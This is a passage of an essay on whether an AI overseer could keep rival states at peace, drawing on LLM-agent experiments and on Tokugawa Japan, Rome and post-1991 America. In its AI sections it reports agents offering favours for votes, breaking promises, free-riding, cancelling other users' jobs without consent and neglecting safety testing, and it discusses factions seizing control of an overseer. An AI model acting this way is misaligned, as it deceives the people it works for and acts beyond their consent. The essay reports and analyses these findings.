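The case for a supreme authority rests on its overwhelming force, and in this experiment the leader used the same force to collect bribes. An AI overseer might have no use for money, but the officials and engineers who maintain it would. The comparison is limited because each group had a new leader every round, so no leader could earn a reputation for honesty. A permanent ruler might take less, to keep the pool productive, or more, because nobody else would ever have a turn.

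### AI agents with an AI manager

Researchers have also run such games with language models that choose their own moves. In an early example, *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explored Hobbes's theory of the social contract by placing AI agents in a simulated world where each could farm, trade or attack others for food and land.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) made one agent in each group of five the manager. The agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. The manager saw what each one contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward individuals. Adding a manager raised the share of cases in which copies of Grok 3 contributed something from 16% to 100%. For copies of Qwen Plus, the share rose from 0% to 56–76%, but the Qwen Plus copies kept breaking promises.

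These figures overstate the effect of enforcement, because the groups with a manager could also talk to each other and the groups left alone could not. Talk without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Groups of five different models that could all talk provide a fairer test. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. Enforcement therefore mattered mainly where one of the agents was inclined to cheat.

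The models also competed for the manager's post. When it carried a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours in exchange for votes, including three that had made no such offers when it was unpaid. Elections rarely removed managers. Groups in which every member was the same model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues ran each set-up only five times, and newer models have since surpassed the ones they tested, so small differences between models mean little.

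Punishment by other players makes people cooperate more, but it may not work among AI agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish lowered the agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that models trained to reason before they answer become free-riders in public goods games. If governments let AI systems bargain for them, those systems may depend more on a central enforcer than human negotiators would.

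### One AI for everyone, or one each

Rivals who hand their affairs to a single AI, as *Freeing Thucydides* imagines, might also gain simply because one system can plan for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users had different goals but shared a limited resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a group's food order.

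In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. As teams grew, more of the agents did nothing. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

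Much of the gap came from poor coordination, which a team could fix without a powerful ruler. Adding a lead agent improved the results of teams sharing the computing budget at every team size, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. Teams whose lead put the most valuable work first did better than the single agent in groups of four and eight.

When users shared an order or booking, a single agent serving all of them met a user's special request about twice as often as teams of separate agents did. The separate agents often completed an order before reading what another user had asked for. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change, 47% succeeded when only a lead agent could complete the order, and 73% succeeded when a software rule blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. That rule was an enforcer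 in the sense used here, although it had no goals and no power beyond that single check.

An AI overseer might consist of many agents, and a team can miss problems that one agent would catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. Programs written by a team of nine agents running on Claude Mythos Preview caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by one agent. The teams tested the finished program less often and, when they noticed harm, were less likely to try to fix it.

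The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety requirements with a named safety lead who could change anyone's work. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling all of them that they were responsible for safety. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they warn that a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. That would be a problem for governments that have to approve an AI overseer, and each new version of it, based on tests.

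### How far the results carry to states

The experiments on people support the central step of the argument, that binding promises make war less likely when one side is about to become stronger. Quek also looked for the same reasoning in Japanese records from 1941. The total American oil embargo that began that August made Japan's leaders certain that their country would soon be weaker. Quek concludes that the historical evidence agrees with the experiment.

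The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to governments. In Quek's experiment, a war cost each student one dollar. Quek suggests that leaders with lives at stake would be less trusting, in which case the laboratory understates the effect of enforcement. But the high-cost games in Nanjing suggest that leaders facing a very destructive war would also be more reluctant to start one. Unlike students, who decide alone and can try again in the next round, a government answers to other people and may not survive a defeat.

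The experiments on AI agents are a poor guide to how states behave, because the agents' conduct varied so much with the model and the instructions. They are more useful as evidence about the kind of agents an AI overseer might be built from, though an agent that shares a calendar well might behave quite differently in command of an army.

In both war experiments, the experimenters, who stood outside the game and fully controlled it, supplied an enforcer that worked from the first round. The students didn't have to help create it or give up weapons to it. They had no reason to suspect that it secretly worked for their opponent, and none of them could seize it. States would have to build their enforcer while they were still armed rivals.

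## Tokugawa Japan: a hegemon that kept rival lords from fighting

Japan's lords had fought each other for more than a century when one of them, Tokugawa Ieyasu, defeated his main rivals at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600. He took the title of shogun, or military ruler, in 1603 and destroyed the last serious rival house at Osaka in 1615. For more than two centuries afterwards, no lord went to war with another. This is probably the best historical evidence that a supreme authority can keep rivals at peace, but because Ieyasu established his authority by conquest, it doesn't show that rivals can create one without fighting.

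The shogun was a hegemon with limited means. His government, the shogunate, directly controlled about 15% of the country measured by farm output, according to Works in Progress' *How Japan stopped civil war*. Some 260 lords governed most of the rest, setting their own taxes, running their own courts and keeping their own armies. At least three quarters of the samurai, the warrior class, served the lords rather than the shogun, according to Bolitho's *The han* (2008). A large enough coalition of lords could have beaten him, and many of the shogunate's policies were meant to stop one from forming.

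### Hostages for everyone at once

Before 1600, neighbouring lords who wanted peace were like Fearon's gunslingers, each tempted to attack for fear of being attacked. They often exchanged hostages, usually a wife or child, as a guarantee of good behaviour. Amyx (1997) explains in *Sankin Kotai* that this was not enough, because a lord usually had one wife and a limited number of heirs and so could reassure only a few neighbours. If he had many sons, losing one would matter less to him, and the guarantee would be weaker.

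The shogunate required every lord to keep his wife and heir permanently in Edo, now Tokyo, as hostages. They guaranteed his conduct towards the other lords as well as the shogun. An army that attacked Edo would also have endangered the families of all the other lords, which gave those lords a reason to stop it. Checkpoint guards watched for guns entering the city and women leaving it.

Amyx argues that historians who describe this arrangement only as coercion overlook the security it gave lords against each other. Many lords built houses in Edo and sent hostages voluntarily after Sekigahara, decades before the shogunate made the practice law in 1635. They may have done so only because they knew the Tokugawa had won. Still, even a lord who hated the arrangement had less to fear from his neighbours than lords had two generations earlier.

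### Keeping every lord from growing stronger

Killing a hostage punishes a breach after it happens, but most of the other rules kept any lord from becoming strong enough to attempt one. In effect, they prevented Powell's condition for war from being met, because no lord's power could grow fast enough to outweigh the value of peace.

The best-known rule, alternate attendance, required lords to live in Edo themselves, usually every other year, and to bring hundreds or thousands of retainers. From the early eighteenth century, between 250,000 and 300,000 people lived in the more than 600 compounds that the domains maintained there, according to *Lordly Pageantry* (Vaporis 2005). *Constraining the Samurai* (Steele, Paik and Tanaka 2017) cites an estimate that in the nineteenth century the lord of Tosa spent roughly two thirds of his revenue on these compounds and their staff. That estimate covers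 only one domain, and the lord would have had to pay many of the samurai among the staff wherever they lived.

Under the sankin kōtai system, lords spent money on mansions and processions that they could otherwise have spent on troops. Historians often say the shogunate designed the system to ruin the lords, though *Exploring Japan's "Sankin Kōtai" System* points out that the shogunate repeatedly told them to spend less on it. The shogunate also made lords supply men and materials for castles, roads and dikes, which strained even the richest of them. Lords on duty in Edo had to help defend the city, so some of the forces that might have joined a rebellion were always at the shogun's disposal.

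In 1615 the shogunate limited lords to one castle per province, denying them the extra fortresses that a lord planning a revolt would have wanted (the edict is listed in the chronology of Hall (1991), in *The Cambridge History of Japan*). Lords needed permission even for repairs. Fukushima Masanori lost his domain after trying to repair Hiroshima Castle without it, according to the Japanese Wiki Corpus' *Kaieki (改易)*, an encyclopedia article on confiscation. Such a harsh penalty makes sense as an answer to the security dilemma. The permit rule meant neighbours did not have to guess whether a lord was rebuilding his walls out of caution or to protect his home while his army was away.

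Alliances were more dangerous than walls, because two lords who joined forces could double their strength in a day. The shogunate banned alliances and strategic marriages between lords' families, and even forbade lords to communicate directly with each other. It also kept foreign relations to itself. From 1621 it banned overseas travel, weapons exports and the building of ships that could reach foreign countries, which made it hard for any lord to find a backer abroad.

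The placement of domains helped keep the lords from fighting. *After Sekigahara* describes how Ieyasu redistributed land after the battle, partly to reduce the threat of rebellion. The shogunate distinguished "inside" lords, whose families had supported him in 1600, from "outside" lords, whose families had not. When a domain fell vacant, it usually went to an inside lord, who could keep watch on neighbours whose loyalty was in doubt. The historian Tetsuo Najita, quoted in *Political economy in Tokugawa Japan* (2013), adds that some inside lords held large domains in strategic regions, while others had small ones with no significant military duties.

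One reader of the Works in Progress article, who has edited a series on Japanese economic history, thinks that dividing the lords and moving powerful ones to places where they had no network mattered more than the hostages. There is no good way to tell which measures mattered most, because the shogunate introduced nearly all of them within about 35 years and kept them in place together for more than two centuries.

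### Peace between lords, conflict beneath them

The last large armed conflict of the early period was the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, in which peasants in the south-west, many of them Christians, rose up and an army raised from the domains crushed them. Masterless samurai plotted uprisings in 1651 and 1652 that failed. In 1669 the Matsumae domain, on the northern frontier, fought a war with the Ainu, the indigenous people of Hokkaido. Domain armies did not fight each other or the shogunate until the 1860s. In the same period, wars killed tens of millions of people in Europe and China.

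Relations between lords and their subjects were much less peaceful. White (1993), in *Cycles and Repertoires of Popular Contention in Early Modern Japan*, used a data set of 7,664 incidents of social conflict and political protest between 1590 and 1877, or about 27 a year. Steele and colleagues use a narrower count of 1,787 peasant rebellions between 1603 and 1868, of which 497 were about taxes. Groups of villagers also deserted their land 161 times.

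These protests seem to have kept taxes down. By 1868 domains took between 15% and 70% of the rice harvest, and Steele and colleagues find that tax rates were roughly 5% lower in domains with past insurrections than in similar domains without them. A lord who failed to keep order could lose his domain, which presumably gave his peasants some leverage. According to *Review of James W. White's Ikki*, White sees protest as a rational calculation rather than a sign of misery, and thinks it stopped governments from raising more revenue. An authority that prevents war between rulers may therefore leave plenty of conflict between rulers and their subjects, and some of that conflict may benefit the people who start it.

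### Why lords came to trust the shogun

The lords gave hostages to the shogun, but he gave none to them. He could confiscate a domain, or order a lord to move his whole government, vassals and families included, to another part of the country. In the early decades he did both often:

| Period | Lords affected | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| After Sekigahara | 88 families lost their domains | Japanese Wiki Corpus |
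| First three shoguns, to 1651 | 131 families lost their domains | Japanese Wiki Corpus |
| 1615–1651 | 151 transfers | Yamasaki |
| After the mid-1600s | Fewer than one removal a year | Steele and colleagues |
| Fifth shogun, 1680–1709 | 27 families, as the policy turned on inside lords | Japanese Wiki Corpus |

Counts vary with what historians include. A Willamette University course page gives 213 cases of lords losing all or part of their land in the first fifty years, and 281 transfers.

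*Time Horizon of Government and Public Goods Investment* (Yamasaki, 2020) describes what lords lost through this insecurity. A lord who was moved received about as much land as he gave up, by the official measure, but nothing for the fields he had reclaimed or the canals he had dug. An administrative manual of the period warned that newly cultivated land would not count in a transfer. In the bargaining model's terms, the enforcer took a share of the benefit, and the lords could not know in advance how large that share would be.

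Until 1651, lords could not adopt an heir on their deathbed, and the shogunate confiscated the domains of many who died without one. Each confiscation put that lord's samurai out of work, and by one estimate there were 400,000 masterless samurai by 1651. When the third shogun died that year and left a boy of about ten as his successor, some of them began plotting. This frightened the boy's ministers into letting lords aged 17 to 50 adopt an heir on their deathbed. The shogunate extended this to older lords in 1664 and to all lords in 1683. Confiscations fell, and so did the transfers that had followed from them.

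Lords noticed this change. In 1651 Ikeda Mitsumasa told his officers that he was looking after the shogunate's land, but Uesugi Harunori, born a century later, wrote in his will that he had received his land from his ancestors. When the shogunate transferred the Naito family in 1747, their Edo office was astonished, because the family had not been moved for more than a hundred years.

Yamasaki also found evidence in lords' building projects that they trusted the reform. Inside lords had faced the highest risk of transfer, so they had the most to gain from it. After 1651, the number of irrigation and other farming projects started by domain governments rose in areas ruled by inside lords, relative to areas under other lords. Projects that other people paid for showed no such change. The surviving records list few projects and often omit their size, but the comparison is hard to explain unless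 lords expected to keep what they built.

Amyx attributes the shogun's restraint to a norm of benevolent rule, but fear of an uprising fits its timing better. The shoguns justified their power by the emperor's appointment and by Confucian ideas of duty, which bound rulers as well as subjects, so a shogun who abused the lords would have damaged his own claim to obedience. This norm may well have helped restrain the shoguns. But the early shoguns appealed to the same ideas while confiscating domains by the dozen, so the norm does not explain why the confiscations slowed when they did.

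Fear of revolt also explains why the shogunate kept its promises most reliably to the lords who could have fought back. Inside lords, its allies, were about 40% of all lords but accounted for about two thirds of transfers. Yamasaki's explanation is that outside lords were less loyal and more powerful, so ordering them to move might have provoked a revolt. After 1650, according to Samurai Archives, the shogunate tried only twice to reduce an outside lord's territory, in 1664 and 1866.

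Even then, much depended on who was shogun. The fifth shogun, Tsunayoshi, came to power in 1680 after ministers fought over the succession. He moved his supporters to domains around Edo and often punished lords by transferring them or confiscating their land, so lords faced a higher risk again until he died. They had come to rely on the shoguns' habit of restraint, but no rule stopped a new shogun from dropping it.

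### How the peace ended

Russian and British ships had been appearing off Japan's coast for decades when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American fleet in 1853 and demanded that the country open its ports. The shogunate could not keep him out. It had ordered the lords to defend the coast, but alternate attendance kept them away from their castles for half their adult lives, and two centuries of peace had left the samurai out of practice.

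Amyx argues that foreigners also revived the old mistrust among lords, because any neighbour might now be arranging secret help from abroad. Hostages in Edo offered no protection against a foreign navy. In 1862 the shogunate relaxed alternate attendance and let the hostage families go home, so that lords could spend the savings on defence. Many lords went to Kyoto, the emperor's capital, where some began to plot against the shogun. Later attempts to restore the system failed.

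Satsuma and Choshu, two powerful outside domains in the south-west, moved fastest. Both clashed with Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and learned how far behind their weapons were. In 1865 Satsuma helped Choshu buy thousands of modern rifles through foreign merchants in Nagasaki, and the two formed a secret alliance the following year. The old rules had been meant to prevent such arms purchases and alliances. In 1866 Choshu defeated an army of domain forces sent by the shogunate. The shogun resigned in 1867, and the opposing domains defeated his remaining supporters in the Boshin War of 1868–69.

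The shogunate had spent two centuries preventing this kind of rapid power shift. It was also rearming, with French instructors, so its opponents had reason to strike before it recovered. The hostages went home at about the time the rifles arrived, so nobody can say how long the peace would have lasted with only one of these changes.

Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2017), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, argue that Western pressure made the divided Tokugawa order untenable, since a country of Japan's size needed to pool its resources to defend itself. In 1871 the new government dealt with the commitment problem among the lords by replacing their domains with prefectures.

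### The price of frozen power

To keep the lords' relative power fixed, the shogunate controlled much more than weapons. Most women of the lords' families spent their whole lives in Edo as hostages. The city's commoners lived in 1,500 to 2,000 fenced blocks whose gates closed at night, although no enemy threatened the city. By the late eighteenth century the shogunate admitted two Dutch and ten Chinese ships a year, while about 15,000 ships a year arrived in Britain from foreign ports. The samurai, about 6% of the population, had little soldiering to do and lived largely on hereditary stipends, and most were poor.

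But alternate attendance also brought economic gains. Lords needed cash to live in Edo, so they sold rice in Osaka, where merchants developed a national market and a system of credit. Amyx credits alternate attendance with much of Japan's economic growth in the period. Works in Progress accepts that stability helped the country prosper, but argues that the measures that secured it often held growth back.

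The shogunate never completely froze the balance of power, because wealth kept shifting even in peacetime. Lords and samurai lived on rice taxes, and as trade grew they fell into debt to merchants who officially ranked far below them. The shogunate could tolerate this for a long time because merchants had no armies. But it could not withstand the spread of cheap modern rifles, which any domain with money and a port could buy.

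A world authority would face no foreign fleet, but someone under its rule could still invent a new weapon. If it kept the peace as the Tokugawa did, it would have to watch for anything that might make one state much stronger than its neighbours, including ordinary research and trade. If growth became as fast as *Freeing Thucydides* predicts, the authority would have to hold back much of it or share it evenly.

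An authority with overwhelming force could let its subjects grow at different speeds, since none of them could challenge it. The shogun could not, because the lords together were stronger than he was. But their strength was also a large part of why he left them alone after 1651, and disarmed states would have no such strength to restrain an overseer.

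## The Roman Empire: war over who controls the authority

Between 1615 and the 1860s, nobody fought a war over who should be shogun. Roman emperors were far stronger than the shoguns, because no subject kept a private army and every legion swore loyalty to the emperor. But Roman armies repeatedly fought each other over who should be emperor. A supreme authority may stop its subjects from fighting among themselves and, in doing so, give them a new reason to fight, which is to control that authority.

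### Peace in the provinces

Augustus became the first emperor after defeating his last rival, Mark Antony, in 31 BC. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2021) describes the empire's first two centuries, the Pax Romana, as stable and prosperous. Greek cities and Gallic tribes that had regularly fought their neighbours no longer did. The emperors kept most of the army on the frontiers, and Rome, which had outgrown its old walls, built no new ones until the 270s. Between Augustus's victory and the end of 192, Romans fought only one large civil war, in 68 and 69.

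The evidence for this peace is uneven. Ancient historians would almost certainly have recorded a major war between provinces, but most of them belonged to the governing class and took little interest in local violence, so too little of it is on record for a count like White's for Japan. Provincials also rebelled against Rome itself. The Jews did so three times between 66 and 135, and the revolt of the Batavi, who lived near the mouth of the Rhine, takes up much of the fourth book of Tacitus's *Histories*, according to the contents page of Project Gutenberg's edition.

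Perhaps the best sign that imperial authority kept neighbouring cities from fighting is that some of them fought when it broke down. Tacitus reports that during the civil war Lyon and Vienne revived an old feud, and fought more often and more savagely than loyalty to rival emperors could explain. In North Africa, he writes, Oea and Leptis went from stealing each other's crops and cattle to pitched battles. These are only two stories from one author, but they suggest that Roman rule had suppressed local rivalries without ending them.

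### Three rounds of civil war

Nero killed himself on 9 June 68, after the Senate and his guards deserted him. According to the chronology in the Project Gutenberg edition, Galba, the governor of Nearer Spain, was declared emperor a week later. In January 69 the legions on the Rhine chose their own commander, Vitellius, and the palace guard in Rome murdered Galba in favour of Otho. Vitellius's army defeated Otho in April. In July the eastern legions proclaimed Vespasian, whose supporters stormed Rome in December and killed Vitellius. Tacitus wrote that the war had revealed a secret of the empire, that an emperor could be made outside Rome.

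The second round began when conspirators murdered Commodus on the last day of 192. The palace guard killed his successor, Pertinax, after less than three months and sold the throne to the highest bidder. Three provincial armies then put forward their own commanders: Septimius Severus on the Danube, Pescennius Niger in Syria and Clodius Albinus in Britain. Severus could not fight both rivals at once, so he gave Albinus the title of Caesar, which marked him as heir. After defeating Niger, Severus turned on Albinus and gave the title to his own son. Albinus died after losing a battle near Lyon in 197.

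This was a clear commitment problem. Severus and Albinus both gained from their bargain while Niger was alive, but Niger's defeat made Severus much stronger, and nobody could then hold him to the bargain.

Soldiers on the Rhine murdered the emperor Severus Alexander in 235. Over the next 49 years more than twenty men ruled as emperor, six of them in 238, and most died violently. Armies that should have been guarding the frontiers fought each other. The Persians captured an emperor in 260, and large parts of the west and east broke away for some years under their own rulers.

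Diocletian, who took power in 284, tried to fix the succession by sharing the empire among two senior emperors and two junior ones who would later replace them. The arrangement survived one planned handover. According to Wikipedia's *List of wars of succession in Europe*, the next series of civil wars began in 306, when one of the new senior emperors died, and lasted until 324. The list includes two more before the end of the century.

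### How emperors died

Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, studied the 69 men who ruled the unified empire up to the death of Theodosius in 395. *Time-to-death of Roman emperors followed distinct pattern* (2019), a summary from the study's publisher, reports that 43 of them (62%) were assassinated, killed themselves or died in combat. The count includes emperors who died fighting foreign enemies, so it somewhat overstates how many died in struggles for the throne. Ancient accounts also disagree about how some of the emperors died.

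Saleh studied how an emperor's risk of violent death changed with time in power, as engineers study how a machine part's risk of failure changes with time in service. The risk was high in the first year, fell until about the eighth, and rose again after the twelfth. His fitted curve, which Ramos and colleagues reprint, implies a risk of about 16% in the first year, 4–5% in the eighth for an emperor who survived that long, and 14% in the fifteenth.

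New emperors may have been at risk because they had not yet shown they could do the job. Saleh attributes the later rise in risk to old enemies regrouping or new ones appearing, according to Live Science's *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*. The evidence for that rise comes from fairly few long reigns. Ramos and colleagues fitted a different curve to the same data and also found a jump in risk, at 13 years. They estimate that about a quarter of emperors would never have died violently, however long they ruled.

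Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer than those who gained it in other ways. An emperor's home province made no detectable difference. An inherited title may have discouraged challengers, or sons may have inherited mostly in calm periods, when any emperor would have been safer.

### Why claimants had to fight

The emperor controlled the army, the treasury and every important appointment, so whoever won the throne won almost everything. A claimant could not settle for a share unless the winner would honour the deal later, and Severus had broken such a deal. Severus left the empire jointly to his two sons, but within a year Caracalla had Geta killed in their mother's arms.

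The winner could not credibly promise to spare the losers either, because a defeated claimant was someone whom discontented soldiers could rally round. This changed the calculation for generals who might otherwise have stayed loyal. Suppose the throne is worth 1 to a general, keeping his command is worth 0.4 and death is worth nothing. If he is safe where he is, he should rebel only if he has more than a 40% chance of winning. If he thinks the emperor is as likely as not to kill him anyway, loyalty is worth only 0.2 to him, and a 20% chance is enough. (These numbers are illustrative.)

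The emperor could see this too, so he had a reason to get rid of successful generals before they acted. In 67 Nero ordered his best commander, Corbulo, to kill himself. Other commanders could see that the same might happen to them, so emperor and general each had a reason to strike first, like Fearon's gunslingers.

Emperors needed generals despite the danger, because the frontiers were too long and news travelled too slowly for one man to command every army. A governor with several legions could be weeks away from Rome. His soldiers had their own reason to back him for the throne, since a new emperor usually rewarded the troops who had put him in power. When the palace guard made Claudius emperor in 41, he paid each man about five years' wages.

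Georgia Tech (2020) quotes Saleh as saying that the fundamental cause of the killings was the individuals themselves, not the legions or the system of government, although he thought ambition worked together with political and military conditions. His figures on the length of reigns cannot settle this. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, found that low rainfall along the north-eastern frontier predicts more assassinations of emperors. They propose that troops there depended on local food, went hungry in dry years and mutinied. If their explanation is right, the result points to the emperors' dependence on the army, since drought does not make anyone more ambitious.

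### A ruler who needs generals

Myerson's model of leaders tempted to cheat their past supporters shows why this dependence is hard to escape. In it, a ruler collects revenue from an island and needs captains to defeat challengers who arrive at random.

In Myerson's numerical example, the revenue is 90 a year and a challenger arrives about once every five years. If both sides have 30 captains, the ruler must pay each of his 2.5 a year, or 75 in all, to make fighting worth their while. The present value of his income is 100 if he keeps paying them, but 360 if he stops and keeps the whole revenue until the next challenger removes him. The captains can see this, so they don't believe his promise to pay and won't fight for him.

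The remedy is what Myerson calls a court, a place where the captains meet and learn how the ruler has treated each of them. If cheating one captain leads all of them to depose the ruler at once, he gains nothing by cheating and his promises become credible. An absolute ruler's captains cannot act together, so in this example he can recruit no one if his rivals have more than about 12 captains each. Ambitious leaders therefore do better if they give their supporters the power to remove them.

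In the model, captains use that power only against a ruler who cheats. Roman soldiers also used it when somebody offered them more, or when an emperor tried to discipline them. Myerson notes the danger of a captain whose own followers outnumber those who trust the ruler, which fairly describes a popular frontier governor. After defeating Niger, Severus split Syria into two provinces so that its governor would command fewer legions. Smaller commands made revolt harder but left each governor less able to deal with an invasion alone.

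Meng makes a related argument about dictatorships in *Accessing the State*. Institutions restrain a leader only if they give other elites access to the state and so strengthen his potential challengers. A ruler who wants others to believe his promises has to accept some risk of losing power.

In the model, the number of captains an absolute ruler can credibly promise to pay also falls towards zero as challenges become very rare, because he will hardly ever need them. Disarmed states could not rely on an unchallengeable overseer's need for their support either, so they would have to rely on how it was built.

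### What fixed succession changed

Rome never had a settled rule for choosing emperors, but many later European monarchies did. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| Who inherits | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
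|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whomever the elite elects | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Eldest brother (agnatic seniority) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell explain the pattern by two opposing problems. If nobody knows who will rule next, the elite cannot count on a reward for loyalty after the monarch dies, so they prepare for a fight and may start it early. But naming an heir creates someone with both the motive and the means to seize the throne. A brother close to the monarch's age may not live long enough to inherit peacefully, while a son 22 years younger can wait. Primogeniture left the throne as valuable as before, but it settled who would get it and gave that person a reason to be patient.

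Perhaps only monarchs who were already secure could introduce primogeniture. To check, Kokkonen and Sundell looked at changes over time within the same state and found that the risk of deposition was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. Some doubt remains because they counted a new succession law as in force only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year. Attempts to introduce primogeniture that failed immediately therefore do not count against it.

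Their later work on civil war deals with part of the problem by using monarchs' natural deaths, which political unrest is unlikely to have caused. Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes its main findings that, across 28 states and 800 years, successions substantially increased the risk of civil war and primogeniture reduced it. The fighting could also spread abroad. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, list the Norman invasion of England and the wars of the Spanish, Polish and Austrian successions among the conflicts that disputed thrones caused.

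The drawback of a fixed succession rule was that it ignored ability. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, though the pattern later reversed. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) compares more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Rulers averaged just over 15 years in power where sons succeeded fathers and about 6 where they did not. But father-to-son succession lasted only in regions sheltered from the cavalry armies of Inner Asia. Elsewhere, survival depended on having a capable commander in power, and customs that let contenders fight for the throne tended to produce one.

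### A ruler that does not die

*Freeing Thucydides* lists among the strengths of an AI singleton that it would not die. In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes warned that people governed by one man return to a condition of war as soon as he dies, unless they have arranged an "artificial eternity of life", meaning a right of succession. An AI overseer might not need an heir, which would prevent wars over a dead ruler's throne and remove the incentive to plot over who will succeed an ageing one.

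Emperors who never aged would not have prevented the three great rounds of Roman civil war. Nero was 30 when he fell, Commodus 31 and Severus Alexander 26. Their opponents did not wait for them to die naturally. An AI overseer's opponents would not have to wait either. They could try to change its instructions, tamper with it during repairs, or replace it with a version that favoured them.

Hobbes argued that a person or assembly with the right to choose the next ruler was already sovereign while the last one was alive. By that standard, a committee that can retrain or replace an AI overseer is the true sovereign, and states would have the same reason to fight for control of the committee that Roman generals had to fight for the throne. Waltz's warning about a world government also applies to the committee.

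A new version under development would resemble a crown prince. Its backers would gain from deploying it early, and a state that expected to do badly under it would have reason to act before it took over. Primogeniture reduced this danger by making the choice of heir automatic. But engineers replace software because they think the new version is better, and rivals would disagree about what counts as better. A fixed rule, such as never replacing the system, would avoid that dispute but would keep an overseer with known faults in place.

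The overseer's long life would therefore end the contest over who controls it only if the people it depends on could not use their work to gain control of it. Emperors depended on generals, and an overseer would depend on whoever maintains its data centres, chips and weapons. Even if machines did all this work, somebody might still be able to instruct the machines.

The states would also need either no way to change the overseer's rules, so that there was no control over them to seize, or a procedure for changing them that each state could see the others following. Preserving the rules from one version of the overseer to the next would not be enough if states could not verify that this had been done. A state that lost a dispute over a change would also have to remain safe afterwards, and no Roman emperor could credibly promise that to a defeated rival.

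The states could try to reduce the gains from controlling the overseer by building one that stopped attacks but had no power to tax or take territory. This would work only as long as those limits held. The overseer would still have more force than any state, and a faction that could rewrite its instructions could presumably remove the limits too.

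## The United States after 1991: dominance without a world government

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other state, but it was not a world government, because it claimed no right to tax or govern other countries. No foreign ruler could take its place by marching on Washington, whereas Roman generals fought civil wars over a throne that any of them might win. Scholars still disagree about whether American dominance made the world more peaceful.

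Around 2010, the United States accounted for close to half the world's military spending, and its ocean-going navy was stronger than all the others combined. Even during its atomic monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, it had faced a Soviet army that was stronger on land. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro called the new system unipolar, meaning that it had only one great power and that its states remained legally equal, with no authority above them. He wrote that his theory would no longer apply if the strongest state controlled how all the others behaved abroad. An AI overseer would have that control. The American record therefore shows the effects of a very large lead without supreme authority.

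### Why a large lead might prevent war

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American lead was durable and peaceful. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead. After 1991 no other state could hope to win such a contest or was likely to risk making an enemy of the United States. In the bargaining model's terms, no foreseeable shift in power was large enough to start a war over leadership.

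Wohlforth expected other states to compete less with each other too, because the United States could maintain alliances and institutions that eased local quarrels. Once it took a side, both parties would know who would win, so they would be less likely to misjudge the outcome. This depended on American involvement, and Wohlforth considered withdrawal the main threat to the peace. He made weaker claims about disputes between regional powers, or between a stronger state and a weak one without close ties to Washington.

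### Why weaker states might still fight

Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one. He was concerned with minor powers, his term for states too weak to deter that great power. He defined a major power as a state with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat even if the strongest state launches an all-out attack. In practice this means having nuclear weapons, so North Korea counts as a major power and Japan as a minor one.

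During the Cold War, a minor power at odds with one superpower could look to the other for protection. After 1991 it had no such protector. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." A government in that position has a strong reason to build nuclear weapons, and the United States has a strong reason to prevent this, because Washington can hardly coerce or overthrow a government that has them.

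The weaker state cannot credibly promise to stay disarmed, and the United States cannot credibly promise never to attack a disarmed state. As in the oilfield model, the declining side may attack first, but here that side is the superpower. The weaker state's lack of a protector worsens the problem by making nuclear weapons more valuable to it and war less risky for the United States.

Some governments also misjudged what Washington would tolerate. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would not oppose it. In the Kosovo war of 1999, Serbia counted on Russia, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms. Monteiro adds that other states may find it easier to fight while the dominant power is busy. His example is Pakistan's incursion into the Kargil sector of Indian-controlled Kashmir during the Kosovo war, although he notes that Pakistan had begun planning one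 years earlier.

He thinks no American strategy would avoid all these wars. Defending the existing order leads to wars with minor powers, and so does trying to change it in America's favour. Withdrawal would spare American troops but leave other states to fight among themselves.

### Counting the wars

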